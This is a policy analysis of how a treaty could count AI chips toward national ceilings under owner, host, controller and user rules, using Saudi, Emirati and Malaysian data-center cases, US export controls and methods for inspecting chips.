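| AWS and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | AWS runs the cloud; Humain builds and runs Saudi AI models | None disclosed |
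| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | None disclosed |

The Nvidia deal is the easiest to count. Humain will own and operate the data centers, so the chips count toward Saudi Arabia under the owner, host and controller rules. They also count toward Saudi Arabia under the user rule, unless Humain rents them to foreign companies.

The AI Zone's chips are harder to attribute because AWS and Humain are investing jointly and have not disclosed their shares. Chavez writes that AWS will use its own servers, which suggests that the controller rule would count the chips toward the United States. But if a joint venture owned the chips, their attribution would depend on the venture's ownership and voting rules. 150,000 GB300s would be about 380,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's conversion rate, but Fortune (2025) reported that only some of the chips would be GB300s.

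Identifying the operator would not settle which country the xAI project's chips count toward either, because xAI and Humain have agreed to design, build and operate the data centers together, according to Startup Scene's *xAI & Humain to Build Large-Scale GPU Data Centre Network in KSA*. The user rule is clearest here, since it would count any chips that xAI uses for Grok toward the United States.

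Chavez also warns of "drift", in which an operator makes a series of small, permitted additions to a site until it is far larger than the one American officials reviewed. A national ceiling would handle this better than separate export reviews, because 5,000 extra chips count the same against the ceiling whether they arrive in one shipment or ten. The ceiling would still depend on somebody reporting every addition.

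Humain's ownership may change as well, since its chief executive wants to list its shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Mohammed Soliman of the consulting firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that outside investors would also help Humain prepare for an arrangement with Washington like G42's. A New York listing would not change the count under the controller rule as long as the Saudi fund kept control.

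### The proposed Global AI Hub Law

The Saudi communications regulator, CST (2025), published the draft Global AI Hub Law on April 14, 2025, and took comments for a month. It defines a hub as a whole data center or a physically isolated and clearly marked section of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). There are three types:

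| Type | Who runs it, and for whom | What the kingdom would cede | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private hub | A foreign government, for its own use | The foreign state's law governs the hub; staff, premises and equipment get immunities | Emergency entry; power to end the agreement |
| Extended hub | An approved company, for itself or its customers | The foreign state's law governs the company's services | Authority over the company outside the hub; power to end the agreement |
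| Virtual hub | A Saudi-registered provider, for its customers | Foreign courts have exclusive jurisdiction over customers' data and software | Right to act against harmful uses; power to withdraw approval |

Private and extended hubs would require an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the other government, the "guest country". A private hub would have immunities like an embassy's. According to O'Connell's *KSA* (2025), Saudi officials could enter only for a critical threat such as a fire or a national emergency, and the kingdom would promise to protect the hub's connections and resources. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) reads the draft as giving extended hubs the same terms unless the parties agree otherwise, but CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording on their immunities unclear.

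A virtual hub would cede much less. The foreign courts would have authority over what customers store and process, but not over the machines. A French court could order the Saudi provider to hand over a French company's files, but the provider would still own or lease the chips under Saudi law. The provider could also serve customers from twenty countries on the same machines. Counting those chips by legal authority would then require dividing them among twenty states, which is the same problem the user rule has.

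Saudi Arabia's Council of Ministers could end any of these arrangements to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest country ceased, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. The hub would keep its legal protection for a transition period. Al Tamimi & Company give 120 days as an example for virtual hubs and say the bilateral agreement would set the period for the others.

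The draft has apparently not become law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists it as not enacted, and Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) described it as still under review in June 2026. Until it passes, or the kingdom grants immunity by a separate treaty, the AI Zone and the xAI site remain under ordinary Saudi law.

Part of the draft's appeal was that it might make Washington more willing to export chips. According to Computer Weekly, analysts and industry insiders thought in 2025 that embassy status could help the kingdom get chips that American rules then restricted. Washington approved chip exports to Humain that November, though the draft had not become law.

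### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

The proposal extends an existing arrangement, the "data embassy." Reed Smith traces the first one to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg data center so that the state can keep functioning if an attack or disaster disables its systems at home.

The agreement makes the Estonian premises inviolable. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission, and the premises are exempt from search and seizure. EnterpriseAM notes that the two governments wrote these protections into a special agreement because it is uncertain whether the 1961 Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies, would cover a data center.

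An embassy stands on the host country's territory. The Vienna Convention restricts what Saudi officials may do in the French embassy in Riyadh, for example, but it doesn't make the land French. Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg likewise has immunity but isn't Estonian territory. Ashurst's *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move* makes a common mistake about embassies when it describes data embassies as part of the originating country's territory, "like traditional embassies".

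Estonia's data embassy is in one respect a weak precedent for AI chips, because it stores backups and miscounting its machines would hardly affect a national total. A private hub in Saudi Arabia could hold hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents. Such hubs may also become more common. *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat ‘digital bullseye’ risk* (Davison, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that at least 15 percent of nations in volatile regions will have formal data embassy agreements by 2029, up from only a few nations in 2026.

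### Territory, jurisdiction and physical power

The host state of an ordinary data center has territory (the land under the building), jurisdiction (the legal authority to make and enforce rules for it) and physical power (the practical ability to enter it, cut off its electricity or destroy it). A hub agreement could separate these. With a private hub, Saudi Arabia would keep the territory and most of the physical power but give up most of the jurisdiction.

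Physical power over chips is the worst basis for counting them because several states can have it at once. Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* (2026) reports that Iran damaged AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, but nobody would add those chips to Iran's total.

Jurisdiction is a more serious candidate for the basis of the host rule. Suppose Saudi Arabia has a ceiling of 500,000 H100-equivalents, already hosts 450,000, and agrees to a private hub with another 200,000 for a state outside the treaty. If the host rule counts chips by territory, the Saudi total rises to 650,000, and the kingdom must remove 150,000 or refuse the hub. If it counts them by jurisdiction, the Saudi total stays at 450,000 and the new chips count toward a state with no ceiling, so the kingdom could host any number of chips this way.

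Giving every guest country a ceiling would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Two governments could sign a hub agreement when the guest had room under its ceiling and end it when the host had room under its own, transferring 200,000 chips between their national accounts without relocating any of them.

China might still prefer to attribute chips in American hubs by jurisdiction, because that would put chips in Riyadh back into the American total. But an extended hub needs an agreement with the guest country's government, so Washington would in effect choose whether the chips counted toward its total. If the United States were near its ceiling, it could decline to sign an agreement, and AWS could run the same chips under Saudi law.

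### Whose total should include a hub?

The best reason to ignore a grant of immunity is that the host can still cut the power. As at the Emirati campus, being able to cut the power gives the host no computing power, but it matters here because a ceiling needs a government that can reduce the total. Saudi Arabia could also refuse to connect a hub to the grid, stop new chips at customs, or end the agreement and require the guest to leave. Cutting the power without warning would break the kingdom's promise to protect the hub's resources, but it would have made that promise voluntarily. The guest would have legal authority over the building but would depend on the host every day to keep it running. Nighat (2026) makes a related criticism in *Data embassies*, that countries buying into such schemes risk getting old dependencies under the name of sovereignty.

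The case for honoring the grant is that the government with jurisdiction is the one that can carry out inspections and issue legal orders. Saudi officials could enter a private hub in an emergency such as a fire, but not to count chips, so the kingdom would have to report whatever number the guest supplied. If the guest declared 40,000 H100-equivalents and installed 100,000, Saudi Arabia would report 490,000 when the real total was 550,000, and it would be in violation without knowing it. The guest's own government could order the guest to produce its records or switch off the extra machines, but a Saudi court could not.

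This is a strong argument for giving the guest country duties, but not for counting the chips in the guest's total. The territorial ceilings in the European agreement of 1999 also covered foreign armies' tanks, even though the host's police could not simply search them.

A chip treaty could therefore count every hub toward the state where it stands, even if that state has granted it immunity. The treaty could also forbid members to grant immunity unless the guest government has agreed in writing to report its chips and admit inspectors. Both governments would report the hub, but only the host's ceiling would apply. If the guest later shut the inspectors out, the host would have to start terminating its agreement with the guest. Until the hub closed, the treaty could assume that it held as many chips as its power supply could run, so that neither government would gain by delaying the closure.

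Territory would be a poor basis for attributing chips if the host could not end the arrangement. If a foreign state had a permanent lease, its own power plant and its own troops guarding the site, for example, the host would have little more than nominal sovereignty, and the treaty could reasonably count the chips toward the foreign state. The Saudi draft is far from this case because the Council of Ministers would keep the power to terminate the arrangement.

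If hubs counted toward the host's total, they would use up room under Saudi Arabia's ceiling. In the example, Saudi Arabia has room for 50,000 more H100-equivalents, so a hub of that size would leave none for Humain. The government would probably offer fewer hubs, and it could also charge the guest for the room or negotiate a higher ceiling before offering any.

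## Malaysia and its neighbors: Chinese companies using American chips

Washington attached conditions to its Gulf deals partly to keep Chinese companies away from American chips, but Chinese companies were already using them in Southeast Asia. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Malaysia, and some apparently bought them there through subsidiaries. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, describes the region as a potential meeting place for American computing power and Chinese demand.

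### Renting and buying

Renting was legal because American export rules covered shipping chips but not using them remotely. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Shipping a restricted chip to Shanghai required a license, but letting an engineer in Shanghai log in to a chip in Malaysia did not, whether the chip belonged to a local firm or an American cloud company.

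The legality of buying chips was less clear. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company with an ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer itself was outside China. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into its own worldwide license system. When the Commerce Department stopped enforcing that system in May 2025, some exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a source in the chip supply chain who told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips went through this gap in about a year. Nvidia said the department had already told it about the requirement by letter.

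The best-documented case of renting involves Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. According to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. The chips were in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, in a data center owned by the conglomerate YTL, which is also Malaysian.

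American and Singaporean authorities are also investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China itself, which would be smuggling rather than renting. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At $25,000 each, that would buy 480,000 H100s. The figure covers all of Megaspeed's reported deals, so it does not show how many chips Alibaba used in Johor.

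On November 24, 2026, the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist of foreign organizations. The six include Speedmatrix and affiliates in Thailand and Indonesia. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the stated reason was a "significant risk" that the companies would help divert advanced hardware. That is a lower standard than proof that they had done so.

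### How large the business is

There is no public count of the chips that Chinese companies use in Johor, so the evidence of scale is indirect. Malaysia has approved 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Only 55 were operating in November 2026, according to Tan's newspaper, The Business Times. The total covers the whole country and includes data centers that do ordinary cloud work, so it is weak evidence about AI chips in particular.

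Estimates of the Chinese share come mostly from people in the industry. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already contracted for future use in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the new American rules. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports bankers saying that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled. Neither figure is good enough for a national total. Both suggest that developers expected a great deal of Chinese business, but lenders may also have held back from projects with no Chinese customers until they understood the rules.

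### Malaysia's interests and its own rules

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment the government approved. The United States was the largest foreign investor in that period, with about 60 billion ringgit, while China and Singapore invested about 38 billion each. Malaysia would therefore lose investment if it drove out either American or Chinese companies, but it cannot run advanced data centers for anyone if Washington cuts off the supply of chips.

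In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or send them through the country. The permits can help catch smugglers, but they don't stop Chinese companies from renting chips in Johor, because the chips stay there and only the results of their calculations leave.

The government moved closer to regulating how chips are used in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on November 12 the trade minister said Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centers, including their use of high-performance chips. Six days later, he told data center operators to comply with the new American restrictions. After the blacklisting, the investment authority prepared to advise all operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services.

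### The American response

The United States responded by checking the buyer's nationality, then the customer's, and by singling out some destinations. Together, these measures use three of the four attribution rules.

On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied. Under that requirement, which follows the logic of the controller rule, an exporter needs a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the buyer is located. The guidance did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using chips they already had.

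The guidance left renting alone, since Alibaba could still be the customer of a Singaporean owner. The rule of November 19, 2026, which also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, deals with that arrangement. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if the supplier knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese parent. The threshold is 12 million TPP:

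12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

The threshold equals about 760 H100s, which would cost $19 million at the earlier price. By CSIS's conversion, it also equals about 200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so three full 72-chip servers would exceed it. At the training speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take about 15 days to perform 10^24 operations and more than four years to perform 10^26. The threshold therefore covers data centers too small to train the largest models in a reasonable time.

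Dividing chips among several buildings does not always keep an operator below the threshold. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a company provides Chinese customers with 300 H100s, or about 4.7 million TPP, at each of three sites. The company needs a license if the sites are linked, because their total is 14.2 million, but not if they operate separately.

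Counting unlinked sites separately makes sense for an export control aimed at large training runs, because it is hard to train one model across separate sites. A treaty could not count this way, because Chinese companies could use 7,000 H100s spread across ten unlinked sites of 700 each, and every site would fall under the threshold, so none of the chips would appear in any total.

The rule also covers a data center that starts serving Chinese customers after its chips arrive. The owner, the operator or another party responsible for the change must get a license. A data center that already served such customers has 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain one. BIS threatens those that miss the deadline with "future export restrictions", which would block new chip shipments but let them keep the chips they have.

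The rule separately requires a license for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, regardless of who will use them. Buyers with an American parent are exempt, but the exporter must report the transactions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly.

| American measure | What triggers the license requirement | Closest attribution rule |
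|---|---|---|
| Requirement confirmed in May 2026 | The buyer's ultimate parent is in China | Controller |
| Data center control of November 2026 | Companies with a Chinese parent get more than 12 million TPP | User |
| Five-country control of November 2026 | The chip is going to one of five countries, unless the buyer has an American parent | Host, with a controller exemption |

The exemption lets an American cloud company bring chips into Johor without the five-country license, but the company still needs a license under the data center control if it rents more than 12 million TPP to Alibaba there.

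These measures do not amount to an American position on how a treaty should count chips. Washington applies the user test to Chinese companies in Malaysia but has never proposed counting the chips OpenAI uses in Abu Dhabi against an American limit. If Washington asked for the user rule in negotiations, China would surely ask it to count those chips.

### One Johor data center under four rules

Suppose a data center in Johor holds 50,000 H100-equivalents. A Malaysian company owns the building, an independent Singaporean cloud company owns the chips, and a Chinese AI company rents all of them for three years. The first row of the table shows where the chips are counted in this case, and only the owner differs in the other rows.

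| Owner of the chips | Owner rule | Host rule | Controller rule | User rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean cloud company | Singapore | Malaysia | Singapore | China |
| Its Malaysian subsidiary | Malaysia | Malaysia | Singapore | China |
| Malaysian subsidiary of the Chinese customer | Malaysia | Malaysia | China | China |
| American cloud company | United States | Malaysia | United States | China |

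The second row resembles the reported arrangement between Speedmatrix and Alibaba. The May guidance addressed purchases like the one in the third row. If the Chinese company moved from the third arrangement to the second, it would give up ownership but could still run the same programs on the same machines. China's total would fall by 50,000 under the controller rule and stay the same under the user rule.

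The controller rule would also count 50,000 chips against Singapore's ceiling, even though they are in another country and serve no Singaporean company. Singapore might respond by limiting how many chips its cloud companies could own abroad, and the Chinese customer would then look for an owner from a country with more room under its ceiling.

Malaysia would probably dislike the host rule for a similar reason, since foreign customers would use up its allowance. With a ceiling of 500,000 H100-equivalents, ten data centers like this one would leave nothing for Malaysian companies. Under the user rule, Malaysia could host all ten without using any of its allowance, but it would have to make operators disclose their customers.

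The user rule best matches who benefits from the chips, but it is hard to tell who the user is and how much that company is using.

### Users that change by the hour

Suppose a Chinese company uses 10,000 H100-equivalents every night, and a Japanese company uses the same chips every day. A count would attribute all 10,000 to China at midnight and to Japan at noon. If each country reported its highest use during the year, their total would be 20,000.

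Averaging each customer's use over the reporting period avoids this double counting. The parties could multiply the number of H100-equivalents each customer uses by the hours of use, then divide by the hours in the period. China and Japan would then have 5,000 each, which adds up to the real number of chips.

The average is a fair measure of how much computing a company did, though it can look small when the company used many chips for a short time. If the Chinese company rented 20,000 H100s for 15 days and none for the rest of a 90-day period, its average would be 3,333. At the speed assumed earlier, it could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in those 15 days, about 26 times the limit on a training run in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Running 3,333 H100s for all 90 days could produce the same number of operations. Negotiators worried about short, very large training runs could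 separately limit the size of a single lease.

The November rule works differently, because TPP measures speed regardless of how long the chips are used. On the threshold alone, 1,000 H100s for one day are as significant as 1,000 for three years.

### Customers that resell

The company that pays the owner may not be the one that runs programs on the chips. In the example, the Chinese company could use 40,000 H100-equivalents itself and rent 10,000 to an Indonesian bank. Under the user rule, 40,000 would count toward China and 10,000 toward Indonesia, but the Singaporean owner would see only the Chinese company as its customer.

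A Chinese company could hide the same way. A Thai firm might rent the chips and pass them on to the Chinese company, while the owner reported only the Thai firm. BIS anticipated this by covering "direct or indirect access", and it expects suppliers to investigate whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

A treaty could require every reseller to report its customers, and could count any unexplained capacity toward the reseller's home state. The Thai government would then have a reason to demand this information from the Thai firm, as long as Thailand had a ceiling. Without one, a better default would be to count the capacity toward the home state of the nearest company in the chain whose country had a ceiling.

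The treaty would also need to define a company's home state. If Alibaba rented chips through a Singaporean subsidiary, a literal reading of the user rule might count the chips toward Singapore. The user rule would then be as easy to escape as the owner rule. The American rule avoids this because it is based on the customer's ultimate parent, and a treaty should do the same. But it would then share the controller rule's problems, including how to define a headquarters.

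The chips' purpose also complicates the count. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show to customers, and Mustaffa's sources expect this exemption to cover some Malaysian data centers. The exemption spares a lot of harmless trade from export controls, but applying it to a national total would leave out chips that the same company could switch to training a new model.

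### Capacity reserved and capacity used

Most large customers reserve chips in advance and do not keep all of them busy. Suppose the Chinese company reserves 30,000 of the 50,000 H100-equivalents in Johor but uses only 18,000 on average. Japanese customers rent an average of 8,000 others by the hour, and the remaining 12,000 are not rented.

Counting only used capacity would put 18,000 chips in China's total, 8,000 in Japan's, and the other 24,000 in no country's total. A company could take advantage of this by reserving a huge cluster and leaving most of it idle until it wanted to train a model. Counting only reserved capacity would put 30,000 chips in China's total but leave out the Japanese customers, who reserved nothing.

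The parties could combine the two methods. They could count reserved chips toward the company that reserved them, hourly rentals toward the company that used them, and the rest toward the home state of the owner's ultimate parent:

| Chips in the building | Number | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved by the Chinese company | 30,000 | China |
| Rented by the hour | 8,000 | Japan |
| Without a customer | 12,000 | Singapore |
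| Total | 50,000 | |

If the Chinese company let the owner rent out some of its idle chips, those chips would move to the new customer's account for as long as that customer rented them. Every chip would then count exactly once. Singapore would have to leave room in its account for unrented chips, which might encourage its cloud companies to buy fewer chips before finding customers for them.

Only reservations of installed chips should count. Mustaffa's source explained that data center operators may sign contracts for large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, with half of the capacity set aside for Chinese clients. The expected profit can exceed the penalty for never using the power. A 100-megawatt reservation could power about 71,000 H100s, but the data center might never hold any. A treaty that counted electricity contracts as chips would give China a large total, mostly of chips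 that were only planned.

It is unclear whether BIS means to count the capacity a customer reserves or the capacity it uses. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying when "access" exceeds 12 million TPP. That word fits reserved capacity better, since a customer has access to chips it has left idle. An operator whose only Chinese client reserves 1,000 H100s but normally uses 500 would need a license only if BIS counts reserved capacity.

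### When the owner can end the lease

China's best argument against the user rule is that a tenant does not have secure control. The Singaporean company could refuse to renew the lease, Malaysia could tell the landlord to close the site to Chinese customers, and Washington could withhold replacement chips from both. The events of November 2026 show that this concern is realistic. If a company in China owned the same 50,000 H100-equivalents at home, neither government could turn them off so easily.

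China could reasonably ask for rented chips to count for less than owned ones, since a company can lose access to chips it rents. But a discount would let Chinese companies get around the ceiling by renting. If rented chips counted for half, a company could replace 50,000 chips at home with 100,000 in Johor without changing China's total. It would be better to remove the chips from China's total on the day the company loses access, which would free room under the ceiling for other chips.

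That room would be less useful to China than to most countries, because American export controls limit the chips China can buy to fill it. China might accept the user rule only if the treaty also protected existing leases from sudden cancellation or allowed it to buy replacement chips. The United States would find it hard to promise either while it treated Chinese access to advanced chips as a security threat.

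Beijing could add that Washington has treated location inconsistently. A January 2026 Federal Register rule allowed case-by-case review of applications to export certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China, but kept a presumption of denial for buyers outside China with a Chinese parent company. A Chinese company was therefore more likely to get permission to install an H200 in Shanghai than in Johor, although both the controller rule and the user rule would count the chip toward China in either place.

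### Objections from hosts and the industry

Host countries gain less from the American rules than their compliance suggests. A Malaysian cloud company with only Malaysian customers now needs a license for chips that an American competitor can bring into the same industrial park without one. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reports that the restrictions add uncertainty to an industry already facing questions about financing and returns. Malaysia could face worse if it failed to cooperate, because BIS lists import restrictions and new license requirements among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion.

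A treaty based on the user rule would need much the same cooperation from Malaysia. The treaty could offer Malaysia better terms, such as equal treatment for Malaysian and American cloud companies and a say in how the rules change. Malaysia would also have more reason to collect accurate information about Chinese customers if China had signed too, because doing so would be less likely to drive away Chinese investment.

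Cloud companies object to the work and the legal risk. They must find out who ultimately owns each customer, watch for changes after a sale, and decide whether their sites are linked. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This would make those customers easier to count, but a company could not use idle machines in one part of its system to handle a rush of work in the other.

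The firm also calls BIS's account of the past "contestable". BIS makes legal claims about data centers that served Chinese customers before the November rule, when its published opinions had treated cloud computing as outside its export controls. A treaty could avoid that dispute by counting existing leases from the day it took effect and not penalizing earlier ones. Companies would then have less reason to conceal existing Chinese customers, though they would still have some reason to if China was at its ceiling.

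## What can be measured and inspected under each rule

A negotiator could estimate today how many chips the United States and China would have under the host rule or the controller rule. Published figures for the user rule cover only a few American companies, and there seem to be none for the owner rule.

### Estimates by territory

Researchers linked to Oxford University have counted the places where large cloud companies rent out AI chips. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes three measures of a country's computing power: what is on its territory, what is in data centers its companies own, and what comes from its companies' chips. The first matches the host rule, the second is close to the controller rule, and the third corresponds to none of the four rules.

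The study covers nine public cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe that together hold about 70 percent of the world market. These companies divide their services into cloud regions, or clusters of connected data centers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips and gives their locations. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives the split by company nationality.

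| | Regions with AI chips on its territory | Regions with AI chips run by its companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (for companies, Europe) | 27 | 6 |
| All other countries | 57 | 0 |

The figure is zero because the study left out cloud providers from everywhere else. At least 61 of the 87 American-run regions must be abroad, because the United States hosts only 26 regions.

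These counts ignore size, so a region with 500 chips counts the same as one with 500,000. For an earlier round of the census, described in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used providers' websites and customer menus in October 2023 to see which Nvidia models each region offered. They could not find out how many chips each region had, because providers treat those numbers as highly confidential. None of the ten experts they interviewed, including three from large cloud companies, would or could supply any figures. The OECD worked with Oxford researchers on the same method because the data are public and cheap to collect, but it acknowledges the same gap in *The geography of AI compute*.

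Customs records give a better idea of quantity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses them to estimate that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. An older Epoch AI count of known clusters put about three-quarters in the United States and 15 percent in China as of May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because so little is public about China's facilities.

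Customs records can also put chips in the wrong country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A count based only on Malaysia's records would have left those chips in Malaysia's total.

### Estimates by company

Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries to find out who runs data centers outside the United States. They found 775 projects, worth $360 billion, in 123 of those countries. They started with an AI search tool, reviewed the entries by hand and stopped collecting in the third quarter of 2024. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so they used investment value as a substitute for computing power.

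American companies operate 18 percent of the projects, but these account for 48 percent of the total value and 56 percent of the value among projects with a reported AI purpose. Projects run by Chinese companies account for 5 percent of the total value, and those run by other companies in their own countries account for 11 percent. The remaining 36 percent is in projects with no identified operator, perhaps because the sample includes planned projects that had not yet announced one. The American share of the value could therefore be between 48 and 84 percent.

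For a worldwide figure, Richardson and colleagues add an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

American jurisdiction might thus reach 76 percent of the total. Using 84 percent instead of 48 would raise that share to 93 percent. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because the standard search question was about "sovereign compute projects", which probably favored projects with government backing, and because public sources cover China poorly.

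Epoch AI works from chip sales instead of buildings. It estimates how many chips Nvidia and other suppliers have sold, then divides them among buyers using financial reports, analysts' estimates and capital spending. By its estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total.

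The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the roughly 1.1 million in the ownership data would raise the Chinese share to about 9 percent. The full range gives about 7 to 13 percent.

Epoch AI's figures fit the controller rule better than the owner rule, although Epoch AI describes them as figures on ownership. It assigns chips to companies without strict legal criteria and may credit a technology company with chips that outside investors partly own. Its data would not distinguish the Irish subsidiary in the opening example from the American parent, and they do not show where a company's chips are.

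### Estimates by user

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five AI developers, all American: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Its median estimates for December 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 30 percent of the world total.

Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The figure for Google DeepMind could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million because it is unclear how Google divides its chips among its AI lab, other products and cloud customers. Much of this uncertainty would not affect a national total, since chips that Google uses itself count toward the United States whichever team has them. But the parties would need to know how many chips Google and other cloud companies rent to foreign customers, which Epoch AI does not estimate.

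### What nobody can yet fill in

The estimates above fill only half of a table of national shares:

| Rule | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Host | About 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Controller | At least 71% | Just over 5%, or about 9% with smuggled chips | Unknown, but at most 24% |
| User | At least 30% | Unknown | Unknown |

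The table also doesn't show how many chips American companies control outside the United States, a number negotiators would probably argue about. Both double ceilings and compensation through unequal ceilings would depend on it. The host and controller shares aren't enough to calculate it. If 72 percent of the world's computing power is in the United States and five American companies control 71 percent, those companies could have anywhere from none to 28 percent of the world total abroad, or up to about 5.6 million H100-equivalents.

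American companies would control about 2.7 million H100-equivalents outside the United States if the 48 percent share that Richardson and colleagues found applied to all computing power there. Since their sample covers China poorly, it may be safer to leave China out, which lowers the figure to 1.7 million. Both figures are rough guesses that apply investment shares from 2024 to chips installed since, so neither would be good enough for a treaty.

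### Finding chips and counting them

Inspectors would have to find the chips under any of the four rules, since they cannot determine who owns or uses a machine they do not know about. Under the host rule, they would need to establish little more than the type and number of chips in each country.

Declared data centers are the easy part. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech method that governments could use immediately, in which inspectors visit a site, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They would not have to open every machine. Suppose the register lists 12,500 servers in the Emirati data center, each with eight H100s, but 5 percent of the servers contain faster chips than the register shows. A random sample of 60 servers would probably catch at least one of them:

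1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

The sample would not reveal a locked room full of servers missing from the register.

Governments can start looking for undeclared sites by satellite, which requires nobody's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts (enough for 10,000 H100s), mainly by their cooling equipment. In the small test they cite, a program for classifying satellite images found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. A building with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container.

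The detection limit depends on electrical power, so more computing capacity will fit under it as chips become more efficient. At the computing capacity per megawatt that Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE in 2028, a 10-megawatt building would hold about 20,000 H100-equivalents. Small sites matter more under a national ceiling than under a limit on training runs. Fifty hidden buildings with 9,000 H100s each would keep 450,000 chips out of a country's total, even if none of the buildings could train a leading model alone.

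Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives some idea of how much outsiders can locate without inspections. Using satellite images and permits, Epoch AI had covered 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. A government could locate more with intelligence agencies and informants, but it would start with more than half of the total unlocated.

Electricity records can help inspectors find data centers, which draw nearly constant power day and night. The inspectors would need the local utility's cooperation, and some other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines, have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 such mines in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. A site with its own generators might not appear in a utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten write that nobody can rule out a facility with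 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government is actively hiding it.

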